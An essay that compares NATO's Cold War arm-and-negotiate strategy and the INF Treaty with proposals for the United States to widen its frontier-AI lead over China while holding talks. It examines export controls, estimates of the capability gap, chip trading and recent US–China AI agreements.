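# Cold War arm-and-negotiate hedging as a model for frontier AI: where it fails and what survives

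## What was arm-and-negotiate hedging, and what did it depend on?

Arm-and-negotiate hedging is a way of dealing with a rival whose intentions are uncertain. A state builds up its strength (the arming track) while offering the rival talks on limiting the build-up (the negotiating track). If the rival bargains in good faith, both can cut back. If it doesn't, the state still has its weapons.

The best-known case is NATO's dual-track decision of 12 December 1979. NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and at the same time offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

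Some strategists now want the United States to use the same pairing with China on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. The United States would extend its lead while holding talks. Whether this is a good idea depends heavily on whether the pairing worked in the 1980s, which historians still dispute, and, if it did, why it worked.

### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

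In the 1972 SALT I arms agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union capped the weapons they could use to strike each other's territory. The agreement did not cover Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. American negotiators had at first wanted to include those missiles, but they dropped the demand in order to protect NATO's own nuclear-capable aircraft and sea-launched weapons around Europe from limits. Colbourn (2023), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, argues that the agreement steered the arms race into Europe, where nothing restrained it.

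In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and took a long time to prepare for firing. The SS-20 carried three warheads, burned solid fuel and was fully mobile, so its crew could hide it until launch. With a range of 5,000 kilometres, it could reach most Western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. That range was just below the 5,500 kilometres at which SALT II, the next agreement, classified weapons as intercontinental.

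The allies disagreed about how much this changed. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised the alarm in a speech in October 1977. Under NATO's doctrine of flexible response, the alliance would answer an attack at roughly its own level and escalate from there, with America's intercontinental missiles as the last step. Schmidt worried that NATO had no missile in Europe to match the SS-20. After an SS-20 strike on a West German city, an American president might have to choose between doing nothing and starting an exchange that would reach American cities. Washington was less worried, since its strategic weapons already covered the same targets, and British diplomats thought the Germans had overreacted. They still backed new missiles because they feared that Bonn might lose confidence in American protection, so the missiles were needed to reassure an ally before they were used in any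 negotiation.

*Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) collects declassified documents that show how the two tracks came together. In 1978 President Carter's officials compared four options: a reinforced status quo, missiles alone, arms control alone, and missiles combined with arms control. They thought the reinforced status quo wholly inadequate to German concerns and feared that missiles alone could seriously worsen relations with Moscow. The combination had milder drawbacks. Getting the allies to agree on the order of the steps was harder. The British warned that the earlier NATO negotiated, the weaker its bargaining position would be, and that talks might become an excuse for never deploying. Denmark proposed a six-month delay. The Dutch wanted to produce the missiles first and decide on stationing them later. The White House replied that it could not ask Congress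 to pay for missiles without a decision to deploy them.

In the communiqué that NATO (1979) issued on 12 December, ministers agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead, for a total of 572. The Pershing II was a fast ballistic missile, while the cruise missile was slower but very accurate and hard for defenders to detect in flight. To show restraint, the ministers also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe. All the Pershings would go to West Germany, but the cruise missiles would be divided among Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany, because West Germany refused to be the only host on the continent. NATO did not try to match the Soviet force, which its planners expected to reach 3,900 warheads by the mid-1980s, because an equal force might have suggested that a nuclear war could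 be confined to Europe, as the Germans feared.

### Two years of talks, then the missiles

Nearly four years passed between the decision and the first deployment because neither weapon was ready. The US Army had to extend the range of the existing Pershing from about 800 to 1,800 kilometres. The Air Force had to build a mobile ground launcher for the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, and the host countries had to prepare bases. American diplomats began negotiating about two years after the decision, when their missiles were still mostly plans.

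Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan had announced the American position twelve days earlier. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its deployment of new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. Most analysts thought the Soviet Union would not accept it, and some in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason. The Soviet Union proposed that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft to 600, and later to 300. It counted British and French weapons toward the American total, which left no room for any new American missiles.

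*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes how the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried to break the deadlock on his own authority. On a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart in mid-1982, he outlined a compromise that would allow each side 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher carried four cruise missiles and each Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225, but it would have given up its Pershing II ballistic missiles. The Pentagon objected to that loss, and Moscow did not take up the idea. More offers followed in 1983, including a Soviet offer that autumn to cut 572 warheads if NATO dropped its 572.

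In November 1983 the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations, as it had said it would. It also broke off the parallel talks on strategic weapons. Most analysts concluded that Moscow had little interest in a deal in this phase and had counted on protest in the host countries to stop the missiles. Moscow had some reason to expect this, since Belgium and the Netherlands kept putting off their final votes, which left Italy as the only other non-nuclear host that met Bonn's condition. According to Colbourn, the plan came to depend largely on the Italian parliament.

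Deployment continued through 1984, and by the end of that year Moscow was quietly signalling that it would return to the talks. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume them, and they reopened in March, when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In October Gorbachev dropped the demand for compensation for British and French weapons. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, he agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In April 1987 he offered to abolish shorter-range missiles as well, down to 500 kilometres. NATO agreed in June, and in July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. Its rules for on-site inspection went further than any before.

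By the end of May 1991, 2,692 missiles had been destroyed under the INF Treaty, 1,846 by the Soviet Union and 846 by the United States. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) report in *The INF Treaty of 1987* that the Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, and the American ones 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. This was a limited step, because the missiles made up 3 or 4 per cent of the two arsenals, the owners could remove and keep the warheads, and missiles launched from aircraft and ships stayed legal. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of violating it.

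### Did the missiles produce the treaty?

Maurer (2019), in *The Dual-Track Approach*, argues mainly from geography that the arrival of American missiles in Europe made a ban on the whole class more attractive to Moscow. An SS-20 could hit Europe or Japan but not the American mainland, whereas a Pershing II in West Germany could hit the Soviet Union itself. An arms race in this class of missile therefore reduced Soviet security more than American security.

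Much of the record fits this account. The final terms were close to the Americans' opening position in 1981. The Soviet side never showed during the talks that it would ultimately sign a treaty allowing the Pershing II to stay, and after 1985 it gave up one long-held demand after another to get rid of the missile. Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head. Memoirs can be self-serving, but he had used nearly the same image in private on 4 October 1986, while preparing for Reykjavik. Moscow also agreed to return to Geneva two months before Gorbachev took office, so his arrival cannot explain the return.

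Colbourn argues that neither the Soviet return to the table nor the treaty was a direct result of NATO's deployments. Moscow may also have returned because the new talks covered missile defence, and it badly wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. To explain the treaty, Colbourn points to the Soviet Union's acute economic problems, strains among its allies, and the Chernobyl reactor accident of spring 1986, which showed what nuclear danger meant. She also stresses that Reagan and Gorbachev were both unusually willing to question nuclear orthodoxy. Bohlen and colleagues give the deployments more credit, but they still think it plausible that events would have gone entirely differently under either of Gorbachev's immediate predecessors.

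Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton give a deeper Soviet explanation in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues. The Soviet General Staff had begun to doubt nuclear war in Europe long before the Pershings arrived. Its war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they would advance less than 50 on an irradiated battlefield and that most of them would die of radiation. Having fewer nuclear weapons in Europe would also suit an army that believed it was stronger in tanks and men. In 1985 the General Staff drew up a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev published in January 1986. Its first stage included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Above all, the planners wanted to get rid of the Pershing II, so this explanation is compatible with the view that the missiles gave NATO leverage.

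The protesters had some influence on what NATO offered. Dutch and West German Social Democrats were considering something like a zero option before Reagan adopted it, and Nitze took his walk partly out of fear of losing public support. It is harder to credit the protests with the Soviet concessions. Bohlen and colleagues judge that the agitation had little effect on the course of the talks, and through 1983 it gave Moscow a reason to wait. The movement seemed to weaken in 1984, once the missiles had arrived and the talks had left the headlines.

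The deployment seems to have helped shape the bargain but not to have brought it about by itself. NATO needed something to give up, since a zero-for-zero trade makes little sense when one side has no missiles to scrap and no plans to build any. The Soviet offer of autumn 1983 suggests that Moscow would make concessions even for missiles that were only planned, although the offer may have been meant mainly for Western voters. But as Burr notes, the NATO planners who wrote in 1979 that 572 missiles would bring Moscow into serious negotiations were wrong about the next several years. The deployment led first to a Soviet walkout. Moscow accepted terms it had refused for years only under Gorbachev, who had his own reasons for wanting out of the arms race. We cannot tell from a single case whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s with no American missiles facing him.

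A narrower dispute is whether arms control requires trust. Gassert and colleagues call trust a key element, and think the reversal after 1983 would not have happened if Reagan and Gorbachev had not learned to trust each other. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that states can open and even conclude negotiations without trust, and that they want verifiable treaties because they lack it. The two views are closer than they look, because Sokov accepts that individual negotiators come to trust each other while their governments do not. If Sokov is right, distrust between Washington and Beijing is not a reason to forgo negotiations.

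Colbourn warns against drawing neat lessons from this history or treating it as a framework for present problems. Hindsight can make it seem that new weapons produce leverage and that leverage produces treaties. Bohlen and colleagues admired the achievement but doubted in 2012 that anyone could repeat it, even for shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe, the nearest comparable case, because NATO no longer had a bargaining chip to match the Pershing II.

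### What the hedge cost

NATO and the Soviet Union each believed they were arming for defence. NATO meant the decision as an answer to the SS-20, but Moscow read it as an escalation. Soviet officials tended to regard the SS-20 as the modernisation of a force that had faced Europe for years, and one of their generals later admitted that they had not anticipated some of the consequences of deploying it. Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, had argued in August 1979 that Soviet planners thought of the missile as insurance, for use against NATO's nuclear weapons if a conventional offensive fell short.

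The NATO decision may also have made the Soviet Union less reluctant to invade Afghanistan. According to a Russian history that Burr cites, some in Moscow saw the decision as the last straw and felt they had nothing left to lose by invading. Soviet forces invaded within weeks. The evidence for this link is thin, and the invasion had other causes, but the episode does show how the arming track can sour the mood that the negotiating track depends on.

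Deploying the missiles also carried a danger of war by mistake. NATO's experts put the Pershing II's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, and West German diplomats realised in 1983 that Soviet sensors would take about ten minutes to confirm a launch. That autumn, as the missiles were arriving, Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for an attack. Sokov counts this among the crises that the opening of talks in 1981 had failed to prevent.

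The decision set off some of the largest protests in Europe and North America since 1945. The treaty did not end the quarrel within NATO, and the allies went straight into another dispute, over missiles with ranges too short for the treaty to cover. Colbourn credits the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe with rescuing them from it.

### The logic in numbers

Hypothetical payoffs can illustrate the reasoning behind the hedge. Suppose a deal to limit arms is worth 10 to a state, an armed standoff is worth 4, and being unarmed against an armed rival is worth 0. The value of each strategy is then its average payoff, weighted by the chance of a deal.

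| Strategy | Deal | No deal | Value if the chance of a deal is 50% either way | Value if arming raises the chance from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and negotiate | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Negotiate without arming | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

*Payoffs are illustrative.*

If the odds of a deal are even, the hedge gives half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7, and restraint gives half of 10, which is 5. If arming also makes the rival more willing to make a deal, so that restraint would have had only a 20 per cent chance of getting one, the hedge still gives 7 but restraint gives only 2.

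Most of that gap of 5 is insurance, the value of having weapons if the talks fail. If arming left the chance of a deal at 20 per cent, it would still be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, which is 3.2 more than restraint. The other 1.8 comes from leverage, the improved chance of a deal. With these payoffs, the hedge can be better than restraint even if arming makes a deal somewhat less likely. If *p* is the chance of a deal when the state arms and *q* the chance when it holds back, the hedge is worth 4 + 6*p* and restraint 10*q*, so the hedge is better whenever *q* is below 0.4 + 0.6*p*. Even if arming ruled out a deal (*p* = 0), restraint would be better only if its chance of a deal were above 40 per cent.

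This makes the historians' dispute somewhat less important. One can agree with Colbourn about what caused the treaty and still think that NATO chose sensibly in 1979, provided that an armed standoff really was much better than facing the SS-20s with nothing comparable. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which the table represents with a 4. The table also simplifies by assuming that a deal is worth the same however one reaches it, that the state survives its own build-up, and that the rival's readiness to deal is a fixed chance, unaffected by what the rival sees.

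### Five conditions

In 1979, several features of the weapons and their owners kept the payoffs close to those in the table. Few people remarked on these features at the time, because with nuclear missiles they mostly existed without anyone having to arrange them.

1. **The arms can be traded away.** Each superpower could scrap this class of missile because it kept thousands of strategic warheads, which Bohlen and colleagues call strategic insurance. NATO's own position was less comfortable. Its arms control group had written in 1979 that the need for new missiles stood on its own, whatever happened in the talks, yet governments lacked the will to rule out trading them all away. *The zero option and NATO’s dual-track decision* treats this as a paradox at the heart of the policy. A weapon that a state needs for its own sake makes an awkward bargaining chip, and when zero came within reach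 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was among those who feared that NATO would miss the missiles.

2. **Building the arms does not itself threaten catastrophe.** A Pershing II in its depot was dangerous only if somebody fired it or if Moscow misread its purpose. Building one more did not bring its builder closer to disaster by any other road. Without this condition the armed standoff is worth less than 4, and so is a deal that a state reaches by way of arming worth less than 10.

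3. **Both sides can count the arms and check the count.** Missiles and launchers are objects, and a treaty can name them by type. Even so the negotiators fought for years over whether to include aircraft, whether British and French weapons belonged on the American side, and whether the Pershing II flew 1,800 kilometres or 2,400. In the last weeks the Americans learned that the SS-20's first stage was practically the same as that of an intercontinental missile from the same factory, a problem that could have sunk the treaty. Vigil, in *The Nuclear Arms Race in Europe*, argues that conflicting definitions of nuclear equality kept the arms race in Europe going, although every party claimed to want an equitable agreement.

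4. **The government owns the arms.** Reagan could promise to destroy American missiles because they belonged to the American state. The exception is instructive. West Germany had its own older Pershing IA missiles, with warheads under American control, and Moscow wanted them gone. Washington answered that it could not sign away another country's weapons. The matter was settled only when Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced in August 1987 that Germany would give them up in parallel.

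5. **There is time for both tracks.** NATO had almost four years to build its missiles and eight to reach a treaty, including more than a year in which the two sides did not talk at all. In those years the weapons hardly changed, so that a proposal of 1981 still fitted them in 1987. Sokov calls patience the greatest virtue in negotiation, and the superpowers had needed it before, since their first substantive arms control treaty came only in 1963. Patience is cheap when the thing under negotiation stands still.

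### The same hedge with frontier AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. In training, a computer runs the model on vast amounts of text, images or practice tasks and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its outputs come closer to what the developers want. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without repeating the training. Training a model and running it for many users both take a great deal of computing power, or compute. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres, and engineers count it in single arithmetical operations, or FLOP. A country's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of its rival's.

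Applied to AI, the arming track is whatever lengthens that lead. The United States would help its companies build data centres and train stronger models, use those models in its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and keep the most advanced chips out of China. On the negotiating track, it would offer Beijing talks on limits that bind both countries, such as a ceiling on the compute used to train a single model or a ban on certain military uses. If China agreed, both would slow down or avoid the worst dangers. If it refused or cheated, the United States would at least be ahead. The lead would take the place of the Pershing II, giving the United States something to bargain with and protection if the talks failed.

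## Would a lead in AI give the bargaining power that missiles gave?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire makes the most direct argument that a lead in AI would give the US this kind of bargaining power. He led policy on AI and China on President Biden's National Security Council, and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, he urged Washington to combine a narrow dialogue on AI safety with "maximum pressure". The pressure would come from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24.

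### Pressure first, a deal later

McGuire does not currently expect Beijing to bargain in good faith. When the two governments discussed AI safety in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about dangers such as a terrorist using an AI model to make a biological weapon. They also distrust arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. They presumably have in mind the INF Treaty, among other concessions, under which Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington. If so, they see a warning in the same treaty that makes the hedge attractive to Americans.

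He thinks Washington has three options. It could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that Beijing keeps its promises. It could keep its current policy and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to scare Beijing into cooperating. Or it could widen its lead, which he considers the only responsible choice.

Widening the gap is supposed to work because Chinese companies still depend on American chips. By McGuire's estimate, China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by buying the American chips they can still get legally, renting others through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries, or using Chinese chips made with American technology. If Washington closed these routes, the gap would grow. Beijing would come to see American models as a serious threat it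 could not match, and might then want a deal that put even modest limits on them. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the Americans to use their better models to catch it cheating and would fear reprisals.

This is close to Maurer's argument that the American missiles in Europe made a ban more attractive to Moscow. But NATO offered to cancel the missiles it was building, whereas McGuire wants to keep export controls off the agenda. Washington would have to offer limits on its own models in exchange for Chinese concessions, and McGuire does not specify any such limits.

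Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a similar case in *2028* (2026). It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to close the same chip loopholes and stop "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington leverage to draw Beijing into cooperating on AI governance and trade. Anthropic already supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. It also competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would profit from the policy whether or not a deal followed. It doesn't say what the United States would give up in a deal.

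*America First Meets Safety First*, an article by Brundage and Werner (2025) in the online magazine AI Frontiers, borrows NATO's phrase to call for a "dual-track strategy" of competing with China while cooperating with it on catastrophic risks. Brundage and Werner accept that export controls have slowed China, but think the controls only delay its getting very powerful AI. They would reassure Beijing that Washington does not mean to destabilise its rule, rather than use the lead to extract concessions. Like NATO, they would arm and talk at the same time, but they do not expect arming to persuade the other side.

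### What made a missile worth trading

The Pershing II was a good bargaining chip for three reasons. It was a specific weapon, and Moscow knew roughly how many there would be, where they would be based and what they could hit. NATO could withdraw it, and withdrawing it made the Soviet Union safer. It also had a Soviet counterpart, the SS-20, so the two sides could trade one system for the other.

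A lead in AI is much less specific than missiles. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, or one might be ahead in robotics and the other in military software. These advantages matter for security only where they let one side do something the other cannot counter, such as breaking into its weapons systems. A general promise to reduce a lead would be hard to write down and hard for Beijing to value.

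China also has no equivalent of the SS-20 missiles that the United States could ask it to give up in return. The closest may be its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The United States has reason to want fewer of these with dangerous abilities, because users can remove the safeguards and no one can recall the copies. Beijing could therefore promise only to stop future releases.

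American engineers still knew how to build a Pershing II after the United States had destroyed the last one, so the usual objection to withdrawing an AI model, that nobody can hand back knowledge, applied to missiles too. Moscow could accept this because rebuilding the force would have taken several years and required factories, test flights and bases that it could have seen. An AI company that deletes a model but keeps its data, methods and chips can train another, probably within months. If someone has copied the weights, deleting the original leaves the copy in use. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, within weeks of its limited release. He thinks that securing software and know-how is almost impossible.

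Unlike a missile, a lead also loses bargaining value when the country holding it stops advancing. A Pershing II threatened the same targets in 1987 as in 1983. If the United States is eight months ahead and offers to stop where it is, China will reach the same level in about eight months at its present pace, and the offer will then be worth nothing. A 24-month lead would make the offer last three times as long, but the lead would still shrink whenever the United States stopped adding to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to use their lead to slow down for safety, but any months they use that way are no longer available for a bargain.

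### How far ahead is the United States?

The estimates of the US lead over China published in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. The most careful come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a rival Chinese model released in June. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tracked both countries' best models since 2023. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, gives the smallest estimate.

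| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | The same model, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking skills only | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
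| Graylin | Frontier models, spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

*For GLM-5.2, the gap is the time between its release and that of the American model it matched.*

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers report results on public tests, whose questions may have been in a model's training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it has never published some of them. On one of these unpublished tests, which involves rewriting a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of school mathematics problems, the same two models scored 95 and 96, because the problems are now too easy to separate them. Averaging over many easy tests therefore makes it look as if China has nearly caught up.

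For the same reason, a small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese models only 2.7 per cent behind the best American ones. CAISI instead uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high.

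Converting a gap in ability into months adds another source of disagreement, because companies release models at irregular intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, describes three methods. An analyst can count back to the last American model that the Chinese one beats, which makes the gap look too long, or to the next one that it fails to beat, which makes the gap look too short. The analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which is how CAISI gets its estimate of eight months.

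The gap also differs by skill and changes over time. In hacking, China's best model improved quickly but was still well behind the strongest American models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

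Some people also quote a four-month gap, which Epoch AI found for the period since January 2026. That gap is between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country. It still matters for leverage because it suggests how soon anyone can download a model comparable to the best American ones.

Together, the figures support a lead of roughly four to eight months. McGuire's starting point is at the upper end of that range but has good evidence. Graylin does not explain how he arrived at two or three months, and CAISI's results make that estimate implausible for the hardest tasks.

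### Would China sign, and would America offer?

A country that is behind has a reason to refuse limits. If the United States and China froze their models today, China would stay eight months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. The INF Treaty, by contrast, left both sides with none of the missiles it covered. A common ceiling above today's level would suit China better, because the United States would reach it first and then wait while China caught up, but the United States would have to give up its lead. A wider gap makes both deals harder. If the gap were two years, a freeze would keep China two years behind, and a ceiling would require the United States to give up a two-year lead.

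McGuire can answer that Beijing would compare a freeze with what would happen without one. If Chinese leaders expected the gap to keep growing, they might prefer to freeze it at two years. So his argument depends on Beijing giving up hope of catching up, but he says Beijing currently believes it can catch up.

Cold War history does not give much support to the idea that a lead brings bargaining power. In 1979 NATO was behind in the class of weapon concerned, and armed to have something to set against the SS-20. The United States had its greatest nuclear advantage in the first two decades after 1945, including four years in which it alone had the bomb. But McGuire writes that nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the first two agreements followed within nine months of it. This is evidence that a shared fright leads to agreements, though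 McGuire rejects waiting for one as too dangerous.

The leader may not want to trade either. In terms of the previous section's payoffs, a large lead makes having no deal more valuable to the leader, so a deal adds less. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want tight controls and no agreement. They argue that China favours limits because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would obey the law. People who hold this view will support the arming track and then oppose the bargain it was meant to produce. NATO had a milder version of this problem when some allies found they would rather keep the missiles.

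Washington has one good reason to bargain even with a big lead, which is that it cannot by itself stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that helps people make weapons. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building tools to break into software, the model never refused. McGuire accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate to protect themselves from terrorists who have such models.

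The build-up could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and prompt it to react. Moscow, for example, read NATO's missiles as an escalation. Bauschard warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out, and act while it still could. China's possible responses, according to Brundage and Werner, include bringing forward an invasion of Taiwan, attacking the chip supply, merging its AI companies into one national champion and cutting corners on safety. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. Both views could be right at different times, since China might be most tempted to act while the United States was still building its lead and deterred once the lead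 was secure.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so only rewards and penalties will stop it from cheating. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare. Pressure can work in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it adds to the doubt that keeps the hunters from cooperating. Graylin thinks commercial AI is more like a repeated stag hunt and national security more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, pressure suits military questions better than commercial ones. But export controls affect both, because commercial and military AI use the same chips.

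### How Beijing has responded

China has publicly asked for cooperation on AI risks and objected to the controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation for it. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour.

Both positions came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes an American rule, announced three days before the meeting, meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and Xi attended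 anyway. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

This is very different from November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out as the first Pershings arrived. A charitable reading is that Beijing takes the risks seriously enough to put up with the controls. But delay makes sense for a country that expects to catch up, and Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), thinks the Communist Party aimed to keep talking and drag things out.

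Beijing has also limited its own companies' purchases of American chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the newest, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. The companies seem keen to buy. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who called the likely effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The government may be protecting Chinese chipmakers, or it may want to deny Washington leverage over China.

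### Trading chips instead of the lead

Chip access could be better to trade than the lead itself. A government can license a set number of a named chip, deliver them in batches and stop if the buyer breaks the agreement. Delivered chips are hard to take back, but they age, and developers keep needing more. Some people have proposed easing export controls in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI safety. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls this unwise because he thinks any such treaty would be nearly impossible to verify reliably.

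A more basic difficulty is that selling chips strengthens the buyer in the thing under negotiation. When NATO scrapped its missiles, the Soviet Union became safer but did not gain any missiles. When the United States sells chips, China can train better models with them, which shortens the lead that was supposed to protect Washington if the deal failed. This is why McGuire won't negotiate over the controls. Selling older chips in small batches, each only after China had kept its last promise, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, but apparently without asking for any limit on AI in return.

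The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Graylin argues that the controls have clearly sped this up, which will leave Washington with less leverage in future negotiations. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chips will become a serious challenge. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On those numbers, China's need for American chips will grow for at least another year. The two views mostly concern different periods. If both are correct, chip access is worth more now than later, which is a reason to offer it sooner than McGuire would.

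### The record since 2022

Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has mostly tightened them since. The controls probably slowed China down, as even Brundage and Werner accept, but they have not produced the lead McGuire has in mind. The largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, and CAISI's recent figures are well below that. McGuire and Anthropic blame loopholes in the controls. Whatever the reason, nobody has yet seen how Beijing behaves when it is 18 or 24 months behind, so we cannot tell from the record whether his plan would work.

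Controls and talks can still go on together. In 2024, with controls in force, the United States and China agreed that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought this was probably the only military use of AI on which they would ever agree to hold back. By November 2026 they had gone a little further, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. The dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September is also modest. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes it as exchanges on how to test models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

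None of this limits what either country may build. A commander can be "involved" in a decision and still rely on AI for nearly all of it. So four years of controls have been compatible with agreements that demand little of either side, and there is no sign so far that they have produced one that demands much. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of the other issues at these summits, including tariffs, soybeans, rare earths and Taiwan. By his own account, Trump did not want to "insult China" just before travelling there, and he put off tougher chip limits, so the talks and the pressure have affected each other.

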